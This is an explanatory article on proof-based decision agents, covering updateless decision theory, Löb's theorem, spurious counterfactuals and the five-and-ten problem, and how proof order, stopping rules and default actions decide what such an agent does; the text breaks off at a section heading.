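# How proof order and default actions decide what a proof-based agent does

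## What a proof-based agent is and how it can talk itself out of the better action

A proof-based agent is a program that decides what to do by searching for mathematical proofs about what follows from each of its possible actions. Researchers in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice good, began using such programs around 2010 to make updateless decision theory (UDT) precise. UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends the policy whose adoption by the agent's own algorithm has the best consequences. But this leaves open what it means for a fixed algorithm to "adopt" a policy that it does not in fact adopt. Proof search answers this by working out what follows logically from the assumption that the algorithm returns a given action. Nobody expects to run such an agent on a real problem. As Soares and Fallenstein explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), it serves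 as a definition of choosing the best policy, so it can assume unlimited computing power.

The definition of a proof-based agent determines what the agent does only once a few seemingly minor details are fixed, such as the order in which it looks for proofs. With the wrong details, the agent chooses a worse action over a better one without making a logical error. In the standard example, it takes an action worth 5 when it could have taken one worth 10.

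### The universe program and the agent inside it

The usual model comes from Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, who developed the idea with Vladimir Nesov. The universe is a deterministic program U that takes no input and returns a number, the utility. Somewhere in its code U calls another program, A, which is the agent, and A returns an action. The agent can read the source code of both programs, its own included. (A program can contain a full description of its own text by a standard trick called quining.) For each action a, the agent looks for a utility u such that it can prove

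A = a → U = u,

that is, "if the agent returns a, the universe returns u". Once it has one such proof for every action, it takes the action with the highest u.

Slepnev's own example, Newcomb's problem, shows the advantage of using proofs to find out what an action leads to. One box always holds 1,000. A predictor puts 1,000,000 in a second box only if it foresees that the agent will take that box alone. Slepnev's universe program U calls A twice, once to fill the boxes and once to see which boxes the agent takes. One can prove from the source code of U that taking only the second box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000, because the two calls run the same program and must return the same answer. The agent doesn't need to be told that the predictor contains a copy of it. Soares and Fallenstein count this as a bonus of the approach, because however the universe program uses the agent,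 some proof traces the connection, and the agent only has to search for it.

A simpler alternative is for the designer to cut A out of the universe, put each possible policy in its place and read off the results. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, grants that this would give correct answers whenever the utility depends only on the action. He sets it aside because the aim is to understand agents that recognize copies of themselves by deduction. Such an agent has to reason about what follows from each of its own possible outputs, and this reasoning is also the source of the trouble.

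### Proofs about proofs

The agent proves statements in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. PA proves facts about numbers, such as 2 + 2 = 4. It also proves facts about programs, because one can encode a program and the steps of its run as numbers, so that a claim about what the program returns becomes a claim about arithmetic.

Proofs, too, are finite strings of symbols that one can code as numbers. So for any sentence S there is a sentence of arithmetic that means "some number codes a correct PA proof of S". Logicians write it □S and read the box as "it is provable in PA that". Since PA proves 2 + 2 = 4, the sentence □(2 + 2 = 4) is true. With ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the sentence □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent. Three facts about the box do most of the work in what follows, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*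 traces them in this form to the logician Martin Löb:

- If PA proves S, then PA proves □S.
- PA proves □(S → T) → (□S → □T), so provability carries over from premises to conclusions.
- PA proves □S → □□S.

An ordinary program that searches for a proof can't determine when to stop. Slepnev and Benson-Tilsen therefore give the agent a provability oracle, an idealized device that answers yes or no to whether a sentence has a PA proof of any length. For "2 + 2 = 5", the oracle answers no, while an ordinary search would run forever.

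The arrow in "A = a → U = u" is weaker than the "if" of ordinary speech. In classical logic, "P → Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so a false premise implies everything. For example, "if 2 + 2 = 5, then 7 is even" is true, and PA proves it. This causes problems for an agent that reasons about itself. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take action 10. Then PA also proves "if the agent takes 10, the utility is 0" and "if the agent takes 10, the utility is a million". A spurious counterfactual is a provable sentence of this kind, "if I do a, then u", that holds only because it is provable that the agent does not do a.

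Spurious counterfactuals can make an action look better than it is, as well as worse. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always returns the policy Low, in an environment where the policies High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. A proof search for the best policy for this program may return Med. The program provably never returns Med, so "if it returns Med, the outcome is 3" is a theorem, and a search that tries Med before High will stop at Med.

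That example concerns someone else's program, whose output is plain from its code. By Löb's theorem, the same problem can arise when an agent deliberates about its own action, even though it has not yet decided and so has no proof yet of what it will do.

### Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □S → S, then PA proves S. In other words, PA can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for sentences S that it can prove anyway.

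Everything PA proves is true, so every sentence of the form □S → S is true, but PA does not prove all of these sentences. For example, if PA is consistent, it does not prove 2 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it does not prove "if 2 = 1 is provable, then 2 = 1" either. Löb found the theorem while answering a question from Leon Henkin, who asked in 1952 whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability is provable. PA proves □H → H, because that is half of the equivalence, so by Löb's theorem it proves H.

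The proof assumes that PA proves □S → S. Gödel's diagonalization lemma supplies a sentence B that PA proves equivalent to □B → S, so B amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then S". Now suppose □B. By the first two facts about the box, □(□B → S) follows, and from that □□B → □S. The third fact gives □□B, so □S follows, and S follows by the assumption. All of this reasoning takes place inside PA, so PA proves □B → S, which is equivalent to B. PA therefore proves B, and hence □B. From □B and □B → S, it proves S.

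Löb's theorem converts a proof of □S → S into a proof of S. The mere truth of □S → S is not enough to apply it. Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* presents a puzzle that results from misreading this rule about proofs as the implication (□S → S) → S. With a little propositional logic, that formula becomes "every sentence without a proof is true", from which it follows that 2 = 1. To apply the theorem to an agent, one therefore has to show that PA proves "if it is provable that the agent takes 5, then the agent takes 5".

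### Five and ten

The universe in the five-and-ten problem could hardly be simpler:

```
def U():
    if A() == 10: return 10
    if A() == 5:  return 5
```

The agent has two actions, 5 and 10, and the utility equals the action. The two conditionals that match these payoffs, A = 5 → U = 5 and A = 10 → U = 10, are easy to prove. An agent that found both proofs would compare 5 with 10 and take 10.

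Benson-Tilsen sets out how it can go wrong in nine lines. Below, "PA ⊢" means "PA proves", and the stars are his.

1. PA ⊢ A = 5 → U = 5. This comes straight from the source code of U.
2. PA ⊢ □(A = 5 → U = 5). Whatever PA proves, it also proves to be provable.
3. (∗) PA ⊢ the agent finds the proof of A = 5 → U = 5.
4. PA ⊢ □(A = 5) → □(A = 5). This is a triviality, but it introduces a supposition that stays in force for the next four lines: suppose it is provable that the agent takes 5.
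5. PA ⊢ □(A = 5) → □(A ≠ 10). The agent returns only one action, so a proof that it returns 5 extends to a proof that it does not return 10.
6. PA ⊢ □(A = 5) → □(A = 10 → U = 0). A false premise implies everything, and here the premise "A = 10" is provably false. The 0 has nothing to do with what the universe would pay.
7. (∗) PA ⊢ □(A = 5) → the agent finds the proof of A = 10 → U = 0.
8. PA ⊢ □(A = 5) → A = 5. Under the supposition the agent holds one proof that 5 yields 5 and another that 10 yields 0. Its code makes it take the action with the higher number, and PA can verify as much from the code.
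9. PA ⊢ A = 5. The eighth line has the form □S → S, with "A = 5" for S, and Löb's theorem delivers S.

PA proves only truths, so the agent does take 5.

Every sentence the agent relied on is true. The agent does not take 10, so "if it takes 10, the utility is 0" is true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. "If it takes 10, the utility is 10" is also true, and PA proves it too. The two sentences are compatible, since together they imply only that the agent does not take 10. Experience will not correct the agent either, because it predicted a utility of 5 for taking 5 and it gets 5. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) stresses that this error is stable. More thought or learning does not remove it, because the low estimate of the better action keeps the agent from ever taking that action, and the estimate is true because the agent never takes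 it.

The difficulty isn't limited to logic. An agent that evaluates actions by conditional probability, and is certain it will not take 10, has to divide zero by zero to find the expected utility of taking 10. Leaving the agent a little uncertain about its own behaviour, a common suggestion, makes the conditional probabilities well defined but can still leave them useless for judging an action. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent concludes that going right would mean it was broken, with all the bad consequences of that, so it keeps going left.

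### A proof that exists and a proof that the agent finds

Seven of the nine lines are routine. The two starred lines go from "there is a proof" to "the agent finds this proof and uses it", a step that needs justification. Under the supposition, there are proofs that the action 10 gives utility 0, that it gives 10, and that it gives a million, among many others. The agent uses one of them. For the argument to work, PA must be able to prove that a proof of A = 10 → U = 0, if there is one, comes before any proof that gives 10 some other utility. The starred step for action 5 needs similar knowledge. The derivation therefore depends on the agent's search order, and on that order being simple enough for PA to reason about.

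The two starred steps cannot be assumed for every agent, because that would lead to a contradiction. Exchanging 5 and 10 throughout the argument gives a second derivation. PA proves A = 10 → U = 10, and the agent finds that proof. If PA proves that the agent takes 10, then it also proves that the agent does not take 5, and therefore that taking 5 yields 0. The agent finds that proof as well, compares 10 with 0, and takes 10. PA therefore proves □(A = 10) → A = 10, and by Löb's theorem it proves A = 10. With the original derivation, PA would prove both that the agent takes 5 and that it takes 10, which is a contradiction. Since PA is consistent, no agent can satisfy the starred steps of both derivations, so something in the agent's construction has to favour one of them.

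Suppose the agent has an oracle, goes through the possible utilities of each action one at a time, and keeps the first utility for which the oracle answers yes. It starts with utility 5 for action 5 and utility 0 for action 10. With this search order, PA can prove both starred steps. The first question about action 5 gets a yes because there is a genuine proof that action 5 yields 5. If A = 5 is provable, the first question about action 10 also gets a yes, so the agent takes 5 without ever asking whether action 10 yields 10.

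The mirror-image derivation fails for this agent. It would need the agent to record a utility of 0 for action 5, but the agent has already recorded 5. It would also need PA to prove that the agent gets past its first question about action 10, which means proving that the oracle answers no. PA can't do this, because proving that even one sentence has no proof would prove PA's own consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out for any consistent theory of this kind. The first question on each list therefore matters more than the rest, since it is the only one that PA can prove the agent asks. In the same universe, an agent that asks about 0 first for action 5 and 10 first for action 10 takes 10, and its spurious counterfactual is "if I take 5, I get 0".

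Some readers doubt the whole problem because a proof can exist without the agent finding it. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the derivation faces a dilemma. If the agent looks for any proof that ranks the two actions, it would have to show that no proof of the opposite ranking turns up earlier, and it has no general way to show that. If its code instead tells it to look for one particular sentence, which gives 5 to action 5 and 0 to action 10, the derivation is valid, but the agent is strange because it is built so that it could never get more than 5.

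The objection is right about what a valid derivation needs, but the problem remains because some ordinary agents that know their own search order meet that requirement. The oracle agent just described is one, and the agent in *Embedded Agency* is another. It spends a long time looking for a proof that taking 5 yields x and taking 10 yields y, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes 5, and otherwise it takes 10. Proofs that favour 10 do not stop the search, so they cannot end it before the agent finds one that favours 5. Given enough time, the Löbian argument goes through and the agent takes 5. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", since all that separates the two actions is that the code assigns 5 to finding such a proof and 10 to not finding one.

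An agent could look through short proofs first and act on the first ranking of its actions that it finds. In the bare five-and-ten universe, that agent takes 10 because the genuine proofs are very short. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they do not grow much when the universe becomes harder to predict. If U is replaced with a convoluted program that provably does the same thing, a genuine proof has to work through the convolutions, while a spurious one bypasses them.

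A test that separates spurious counterfactuals from genuine ones would help, but Slepnev, who calls them "silly" and "serious", wrote that nobody could state the exact difference. A commenter under Slepnev's post proposed counting a conditional as silly when the shortest way to prove it is to refute its premise. The reply was that someone could tweak the formal system to lengthen only some proofs, and so create new Löbian traps for such a test. Any proof that an agent behaves well would then have to depend on details of the order in which the system lists its proofs.

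The rule "take the action with the best provable outcome" leaves several choices to the designer of a proof-based agent. The stopping rule determines whether the agent collects a proof for every action and compares them, or acts on the first usable proof it finds. The outcome order is the sequence in which the agent considers possible utilities, and it decided between 5 and 10 in the oracle example. If the agent acts on the first proof, the designer must also choose an action order, since two actions may both have a proof of the same outcome. The designer may add what Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe, a rule that makes the agent immediately take any action it provably does not take. Finally, the designer must specify in advance a default action for the agent to take if the search finds no usable proof.

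## Deciding when to stop: search everything and compare, or act on the first proof

The most cautious stopping rule is to fix a maximum proof length in advance and decide nothing until the search has reached it. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, described an agent that works this way. It goes through every proof of up to L symbols, records each one that connects an action with a utility, and returns the action with the largest utility on its list:

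```
def A():
    for each proof of at most L symbols:
        if it proves "A() == a implies U() == u":
            add (a, u) to the list
    return the a whose u is largest
```

There are only finitely many proofs of up to L symbols, so this program always finishes and needs no oracle. But unless L is tiny, the search would take too long to run on any real computer.

In Newcomb's problem, let action 1 take only the second box and action 2 take both. The universe program is then three lines long:

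```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if A() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if A() == 2 else 0)
```

As before, there are short proofs that action 1 yields 1,000,000 and that action 2 yields 1,000, and neither proof requires the code of A. The agent puts both pairs on its list and returns 1.

### Why the winning proof must be true

The list may also contain pairs from spurious counterfactuals about the action the agent doesn't take, but these can't mislead the agent if L is large enough for the two honest proofs.

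The agent is programmed to return the action a from the pair (a, u) with the largest utility on its list. PA proves "if the agent returns a, the universe returns u", and PA proves only true statements. Since the agent does return a, the universe returns u. This rules out inflated utilities. If the agent had a proof that taking both boxes yields ten million, it would take both boxes and receive 1,000, so PA would have proved something false. The list may contain utilities that are too low, but they do no harm. A proof that taking only the second box yields 0 adds the pair (1, 0), which the agent passes over because the correct pair (1, 1,000,000) has a higher utility.

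The same reasoning makes this agent take 10 in the five-and-ten universe. The oracle agent that took 5 there stopped at the first utility it could prove for each action, whereas the 2010 agent keeps every utility it proves.

A commenter under Slepnev's post went further and argued that the two honest pairs are the only ones on the list. If the agent could prove two different utilities for the action it doesn't take, they would contradict each other, so together they would refute the action. From a refuted action every utility follows, including one higher than the winner's, and then that action would have won. (L has to leave some room for the extra steps.)

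The agent can know its own code and still not find a proof of what it will do. PA proves that the agent returns 1, since the agent's whole run can be written out as a proof. But that proof describes a search through all proofs of up to L symbols, so it is far longer than L and the agent never reaches it. A shorter proof would have to show that the search finds nothing better later on. As Slepnev pointed out in the comments, this would require the agent to assume that its own proof checker is consistent, which it cannot prove.

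The argument guarantees only the conditional about the action that the agent takes. It gives no sense in which the other action "would have" led to the utility on the list. Another commenter showed why this matters when the conditionals come from something less strict than proof search. Suppose the universe pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and the agent consults a program that assigns probabilities to statements. The program gives 99% to "action 1 yields 1" and 99% to "action 2 yields 5", so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because its premise is false, so the program was accurate. Slepnev replied that such a module can be "100% truthful and evil at the same time". His own agent is safe because it compares everything it can prove within its limit, including that action 1 yields 1,000.

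### The trouble with a limit, and with no limit

A year later, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev criticized the length limit as a "magic constant". The designer can't tell from the universe program how large L should be. Suppose a universe returns 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2, but it returns the 10 only after a long computation, and the shortest proof of that result takes a million symbols. An agent with a limit of 100,000 symbols finds a proof for action 1 but stops before it reaches the genuine proof for action 2. It gets only 5 because its search ended too early, even though no spurious proof was involved.

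Without a limit, the agent's list is never complete. It has to act on the proofs it has found so far, so the order in which it finds them matters. If the first proof about action 2 is a spurious one that gives that action a value of 0, the agent stops and takes action 1, which makes the spurious conditional true.

How badly this can go became clear in 2012, when Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, built an agent that acts on a single valid proof and takes 5 instead of 10. The universe again pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2. The agent A receives a proof as its input and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action a is the best one, A returns a at once. Otherwise A works on the problem by its own means. "Best" has an exact meaning here. For some utility u, the proof must establish

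A = a → U = u, and A ≠ a → U ≤ u.

A proof about what A does when given that same proof would have to contain its own full text plus other text, which is impossible. Slepnev adds a program Q that generates the proof, so the proof can mention Q's short code instead of quoting itself. Let X be the statement "if A returns 1, the utility is 5, and if A returns anything else, the utility is at most 5", where A's input is the output of Q. Q searches through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns it. X and Q refer to each other, which quining allows.

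1. Suppose X is provable. Q tries every proof, so it eventually returns a proof of X.
2. A checks this proof, finds it valid and returns 1.
3. The universe returns 5. The first half of X is then true, and so is the second half, because its premise is false.
4. The three steps above use nothing but the code of Q, A and U, so PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves □X → X.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.
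6. Q therefore does find a proof of X, and A returns 1 and gets 5.

In this construction, A asks for a proof that its action is optimal and gets a valid one. Slepnev concluded that an agent can't rely on just any source of valid proofs, because valid proofs can make it take any action.

Q is a strange proof searcher, though. Nesov pointed out in the comments that Q differs from an ordinary search only in ignoring honest proofs. This universe has an easy proof that action 2 is best, which an ordinary search would accept, but Q discards it and continues until it finds X. Another commenter, orthonormal, asked whether a universe could mislead an agent that searches proofs in the ordinary way, by length, and acts on the first proof of optimality. Slepnev did not know. A reader then proposed several universes that search for proofs about the agent and set its reward according to what they find.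 Slepnev questioned the proofs that the agent would fail in them. For one of these universes, the reader noticed that no agent he put into it would ever reach the branch worth 10, so an agent that took 5 there was making no mistake.

The same failure can happen by accident if the branch of U that pays 10 contains a long computation, which lengthens the honest proof for action 2 but not the spurious proof for action 1. A designer might sensibly tell the agent to look first at actions that probably have short proofs, and the agent may then find the spurious proof first. If the last line of the long computation paid 0 instead of 10, the agent might still take action 1 because of the spurious proof, but action 1 would now be the right choice, and anyone who judged the agent by its winnings would think it had reasoned well.

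### Stopping early in favour of one action

Some early stopping rules are easy to justify because they favour one action from the start. In the comments on the 2010 agent, Nesov suggested such a rule for the prisoner's dilemma. In this two-player game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Nesov's agent cooperates as soon as it has proved that cooperating yields X and that defecting yields Y, with X greater than Y.

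This makes the agent easier for others to predict. To show that it cooperates, they only have to show that certain proofs exist. For the 2010 agent, they must also show that there is no proof that defecting gives a better outcome, which again amounts to assuming consistency. Slepnev agreed that Nesov's rule would probably work, but not that it maximizes utility, because a proof that defecting is better would not make the agent defect. The agent in *Embedded Agency* that takes 5 if it finds a suitable proof, and otherwise takes 10, also follows a rule that favours one action, but in that case it favours the worse one.

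Nesov also conjectured that the favouritism is unnecessary, and that an agent could act on the first ranking it proves, in either direction, and still play correctly against a near-copy of itself. Slepnev found this "very hard to believe". If an agent can stop early on either ranking, predicting its action requires showing which proof it finds first, and that depends on the search order.

### Acting on the first proofs after a second search

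In March 2012 Slepnev combined early stopping with a limit that the agent works out for itself. The agent in Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) decides in three steps:

1. Search for proofs of the form A = a → U = u until there is one for every action. Let L be the length of the longest of these proofs.
2. Search all proofs of up to 10^L symbols for a proof that the agent does not take some action. If there is one, take that action.
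3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest utility from step 1.

The second step is a chicken rule with a length limit, and it protects the agent from spurious proofs in the first step. Suppose a universe pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2, but the agent's first proof about action 2 is spurious and gives it a utility of 0. The proof has to state what it proves, so it is probably longer than the source code of U, and L is at least that large. The second step searches proofs of up to 10^L symbols, which leaves room for the genuine proof that action 2 yields 10. Both conclusions can hold only if the agent doesn't take action 2, so together the two proofs give a fairly short proof that it doesn't. The agent would find this proof in step 2 and immediately take action 2, which means PA would have proved a falsehood. PA never does that, so the agent cannot have found the spurious proof.

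A reader asked why the second search has to go so far beyond the first, when L + 1 might do just as well. Slepnev agreed that L + 1 should work in practice, but preferred a fast-growing function, partly for "psychological reassurance" and partly because it makes theorems about the agent easier to prove. Nesov gave the further reason that if two proofs assign different utilities to the same action and one is only ten symbols shorter, the difference in length hardly shows that the shorter one is more natural. The second step makes the gap large rather than just checking for it, because the agent's readiness to defy short rival proofs keeps them from existing.

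The function 10^L is still a weak point in the design. If a spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the genuine one, the second search ends too early to expose it. Slepnev expected that someone could construct a universe where this happens, but he had not found one. His proof of good behaviour also depends on how the designer writes the universe program, and may fail for another program that returns the same value. He accepted this because two programs can return the same number but pose quite different decision problems.

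### An agent that earns less by searching longer

So far a longer search has only helped, provided the agent had the time. In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which searching longer hurts the agent. Slepnev's *Example decision theory problem* (2011) calls it "Agent simulates predictor". The predictor has much less computing power than the agent and now relies on general reasoning about how such an agent decides, instead of running a copy of it. The agent can simulate the predictor from beginning to end.

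In the formal version, the agent compares all proofs up to some large limit, as in 2010. The predictor searches for a proof of what the agent will do, with a much smaller limit but a stronger set of axioms, one of which is that the agent's proof system is consistent. It can reason as follows:

1. The agent has time to replay the predictor's whole run, so it will find a proof that the second box contains some definite amount X.
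2. It will therefore also find proofs that taking the second box alone yields X and that taking both boxes yields X + 1,000.
3. To take only the second box, the agent would need a further proof that doing so yields more than X + 1,000. It would then have proofs of two different utilities for the action it actually takes, and its proof system would be inconsistent.
4. The agent's proof system is consistent, so the agent takes both boxes.

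The predictor leaves the second box empty, and the agent gets 1,000 instead of 1,000,000. By the time the agent compares its actions, it can prove what the box contains, and none of them appears to affect the contents.

One reader objected that the problem doesn't say what happens if the predictor finds no proof either way, which he expected to be the usual result when the agent simulates the predictor. In *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, LaVictoire (2015) has the predictor leave the box empty if it finds no proof. He also changes the agent's stopping rule. His agent looks for a proof that one of its actions yields 1,001,000, then 1,000,000, then 1,000 and then 0, and acts on the first such proof. If it finds none, it takes both boxes.

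LaVictoire compares two cases that differ in who uses PA and who uses ZFC. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that everything PA proves is true.

In the first case, the agent searches ZFC proofs up to length N, and the predictor searches PA without a limit. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The agent can therefore rely on the prediction, and it proves that taking one box yields 1,000,000. It finds no proof of 1,001,000 for either action, so it takes one box. Its run is finite, so PA can prove the result by tracing the run step by step, and the predictor fills the box.

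In the second case, the predictor and the agent swap, so the predictor searches ZFC for proofs up to length N and the agent searches PA without a limit. The predictor's run is finite, so PA can prove what is in the box. If the box is full, the agent finds a proof that taking both yields 1,001,000 and takes both. If it is empty, the agent finds no proof of either large sum, but it finds a proof that taking both yields 1,000 and again takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

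Replacing the comparison with a first-proof rule therefore doesn't fix the problem, and search length is only part of the cause. The losing agent searches further than the predictor, but its axioms are too weak to prove the predictor reliable. A commenter argued that such an agent may be right to take both boxes, since as far as it can prove, the prediction might be wrong. He still found it worrying that PA proves "if the agent takes one box, it gets 0" but not "if the agent takes one box, it gets 1,000,000". It would have been less misleading if PA proved both sentences or neither.

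Wei Dai had run into the same difficulty with two agents that play the prisoner's dilemma. In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, which includes a proposal from January 2011, one agent has to decide within 10^100 steps and the other has incomparably more time. While the second agent works out the consequences of cooperating and defecting, it is likely to find a proof by simulation of what the first one does. Dai called this "unintentional simulation". A long enough search for proofs includes simulating the opponent, even if nobody told the agent to do that. Once the second agent knows the opponent's move, defecting gives it a higher payoff.

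An agent might stop sooner if it noticed that long searches earn only 1,000. The 2010 agent can't do this even if it proves that fact, because its rule compares actions and doesn't govern how long to search. There may also be no suitable time to stop, because the agent would have to stop early enough for the predictor to follow its reasoning and late enough to have checked that the predictor is reliable.

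The second search in the agent without proof limits adds a complication. A reader pointed out that if the predictor has a short proof that the agent takes one box, the agent might find the same proof. That proof would imply that the agent doesn't take both boxes, so the chicken rule would make it take both. Slepnev answered that the predictor's axioms are stronger, so a proof that is short for the predictor can be very long for the agent. But he added that the agent fails on Drescher's problem anyway, and that solving it would need an algorithm that searches for a different form of statement.

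The time an exhaustive search takes is easier to calculate if the predictor uses simulation instead of proofs. Suppose it runs the agent for N steps and assumes that an agent still running at that point will take both boxes. An agent with an oracle answers within a few steps, so it has no difficulty. For an ordinary agent, let N be a huge number without any pattern. The universe program and any proof about it must contain N, which takes about log₂ N binary digits. There are about N strings of that length, so an exhaustive search uses up its N steps before it reaches the first relevant proof, and the agent loses. If N has a short description, such as a tower of exponents, a proof can be short compared with N. The agent can then win if it keeps track of its running time and works out how the utility depends on both that time and its action.

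### Trusting the shortest proof

Several of these designs rely on honest proofs being shorter than spurious ones, or at least not much longer. In the example with a long computation in the branch worth 10, however, the spurious proof can be the shorter one. This counts against defining what would happen if the agent took an action as the outcome with the shortest proof from the assumption that it does.

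Slepnev's objection about tweaked formal systems applies here too. A system could require a thousand lines of padding in every proof that uses a particular line of the universe program. It would prove the same theorems, but the shortest proof about an action might be a different one, and what the agent "would" get would then depend on how a logician chose to write proofs down.

A defender could reply that nobody has to use such a perverse system. Scott Garrabrant made an informal conjecture in this spirit, according to which ψ is a real consequence of supposing φ if φ → ψ has a proof and φ → ¬ψ has none, or only a much longer one. Eisenstat's reply, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, needs only ordinary PA:

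```
def U():
    if A() == 2: return 5
    return 10 if PA is consistent else 0

def A():
    return 1 if PA proves "A() == 1 implies U() == 10" else 2
```

PA proves that action 1 yields 0, although one would expect it to yield 10 because PA is consistent. In outline, assume inside PA that the agent takes action 1 and that the utility is not 0. Then PA must be consistent, since otherwise the utility would be 0. The agent took action 1, so its search must have succeeded, and PA therefore proves A = 1 → U = 10. PA can also verify that the search succeeds, so it proves A = 1 and therefore U = 10. Since U = 10 only if PA is consistent, PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption. Hence PA proves A = 1 → U = 0.

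PA does not prove A = 1 → U = 10. If it did, the two conditionals together would refute A = 1, but the agent would find the proof and take action 1. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. On Garrabrant's criterion, if this agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and arithmetic would have been inconsistent.

PA cannot refute A = 1, so the misleading conditional is not a spurious counterfactual in the usual sense. PA cannot prove its own consistency, and if it were inconsistent, the agent's search would succeed trivially. Eisenstat traces the error to the step from "the agent took action 1" to "its search succeeded". The search causes the action, so this step goes from effect back to cause. The step is logically valid, but people don't reason this way about what an action would bring about. In a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, an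 intervention is evaluated by cutting the arrows that lead into the chosen variable, so that the change affects only what comes after it. Eisenstat notes that logical statements have no good equivalent of this operation.

Eisenstat's example also works against an agent that compares proof lengths. If the agent searches proofs of up to n symbols, the proof of the wrong answer, that action 1 yields 0, is still short, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n. PA now also proves the right answer, that action 1 yields 10, but only by running the agent to the end and finding that it takes action 2, so the premise that it takes action 1 is false. That proof is longer than n symbols.

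## Choosing which outcome to look for first

With an oracle, proof length no longer matters, so the designer only has to choose the order of the questions. In a 2011 comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev wrote that nobody knew how to reason formally about the order in which an agent goes through its proofs. Three years later, Benson-Tilsen solved the case where the agent has an oracle, asks its questions in a simple order and knows that order. His theorem predicts what this agent does from two numbers per action, and explains why it should ask about the best outcome first.

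### The agent and its lists

The designer numbers the actions and gives each one a list of all the possible utilities, in any order. The agent then runs this program:

```
def A():
    for each action a:
        for each utility u on the list for a, in order:
            if PA proves "A() == a implies U() == u":
                store u for a and go on to the next action
    return the action with the largest stored utility
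           (if several tie, the one with the highest number)
```

This is the oracle agent that took 5 in the five-and-ten universe, with a rule for ties added.

Benson-Tilsen assumes a universe that is easy to reason about, in which the payoff depends only on the agent's action. Any two agents that take the same action therefore get the same utility, so an action this agent never takes still has a true utility, which is what another agent would get for taking it. Newcomb's problem meets this condition even though its universe program calls the agent twice, because the payoff depends only on what the agent returns.

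The universe is also transparent, meaning that if action a really yields u, then PA proves A = a → U = u. Every list therefore contains at least one utility for which the oracle answers yes, so the agent's search always ends, even if there are infinitely many possible utilities.

### Only two entries on each list matter

Write u(a) for the true utility of action a, and f(a) for the first utility on its list. Whatever the rest of the list looks like, the agent stores one of these two numbers for a:

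1. PA proves A = a → U = u(a), because the universe is transparent. The agent therefore stops at u(a) at the latest.
2. Suppose it stops earlier, at a different utility v. Then PA also proves A = a → U = v.
3. The universe returns only one number, so the two conditionals together refute their premise, and PA proves A ≠ a.
4. From A ≠ a, PA proves "if the agent takes a, the utility is w" for every number w, including f(a).
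5. The oracle therefore answered yes to the first question on the list, so v is f(a).

For each action a, the agent stores f(a) if PA proves that the agent does not take a, and u(a) otherwise. The designer can reorder the rest of the list without changing anything. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that the agent stores either f(a) or u(a) for each action, even where it can't prove which.

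### The action the agent takes

Two stored utilities may be equal, so a comparison has to take the tie rule into account. Let one action's value "beat" another's if it is larger, or if the two are equal and it belongs to the higher-numbered action. The theorem needs three definitions:

- Action a is *above* action b if u(a) beats u(b). Otherwise a is *below* b.
- Action a *dominates* action b if u(a) and f(a) both beat f(b).
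- An action is *safe* if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

The theorem is that there is always exactly one safe action, and the agent takes it.

"Above" just ranks the actions by what they really pay. Domination is where Löb's theorem comes in, because if a dominates b, the agent doesn't take b:

1. Suppose it is provable that the agent does not take b. Then the agent stores f(b) for b.
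2. For a it stores either u(a) or f(a), and both of these beat f(b).
3. The agent therefore doesn't take b.
4. PA can verify the first three steps, so it proves □(A ≠ b) → A ≠ b. By Löb's theorem it proves A ≠ b.

The true utility of b doesn't appear in these steps, so the agent would not take b even if its utility were a million.

Now let k be the action that the agent takes. No action dominates k, since otherwise the agent wouldn't have taken it. To show that k is safe, we still need k to dominate every action above it. Let i be such an action. The agent takes k, so PA doesn't prove A ≠ k, and the agent has stored u(k). It can't have stored u(i), because u(i) beats u(k), so it must have stored f(i), and u(k) must beat f(i).

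The other requirement for domination is that f(k) beats f(i). Suppose instead that f(i) beats f(k). The oracle answered yes to the first question about i, and PA can prove that it did, because whenever PA proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. PA therefore proves that the agent stores f(i) for i. If A ≠ k were provable, the agent would store f(k) for k, f(i) would beat it, and the agent wouldn't take k. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves A ≠ k. But the agent does take k, and PA proves only true statements. So f(k) beats f(i), and k dominates i.

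There can't be a second safe action. An action above k isn't safe, because k lies below it and dominates it. An action below k isn't safe either, because to be safe it would have to dominate k.

The agent takes the best action that no other action dominates. Anyone who knows u and f for each action can find this action with a few comparisons and no logic. Benson-Tilsen does it in one pass through the actions, comparing the winner so far with each next action.

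### Five and ten with different lists

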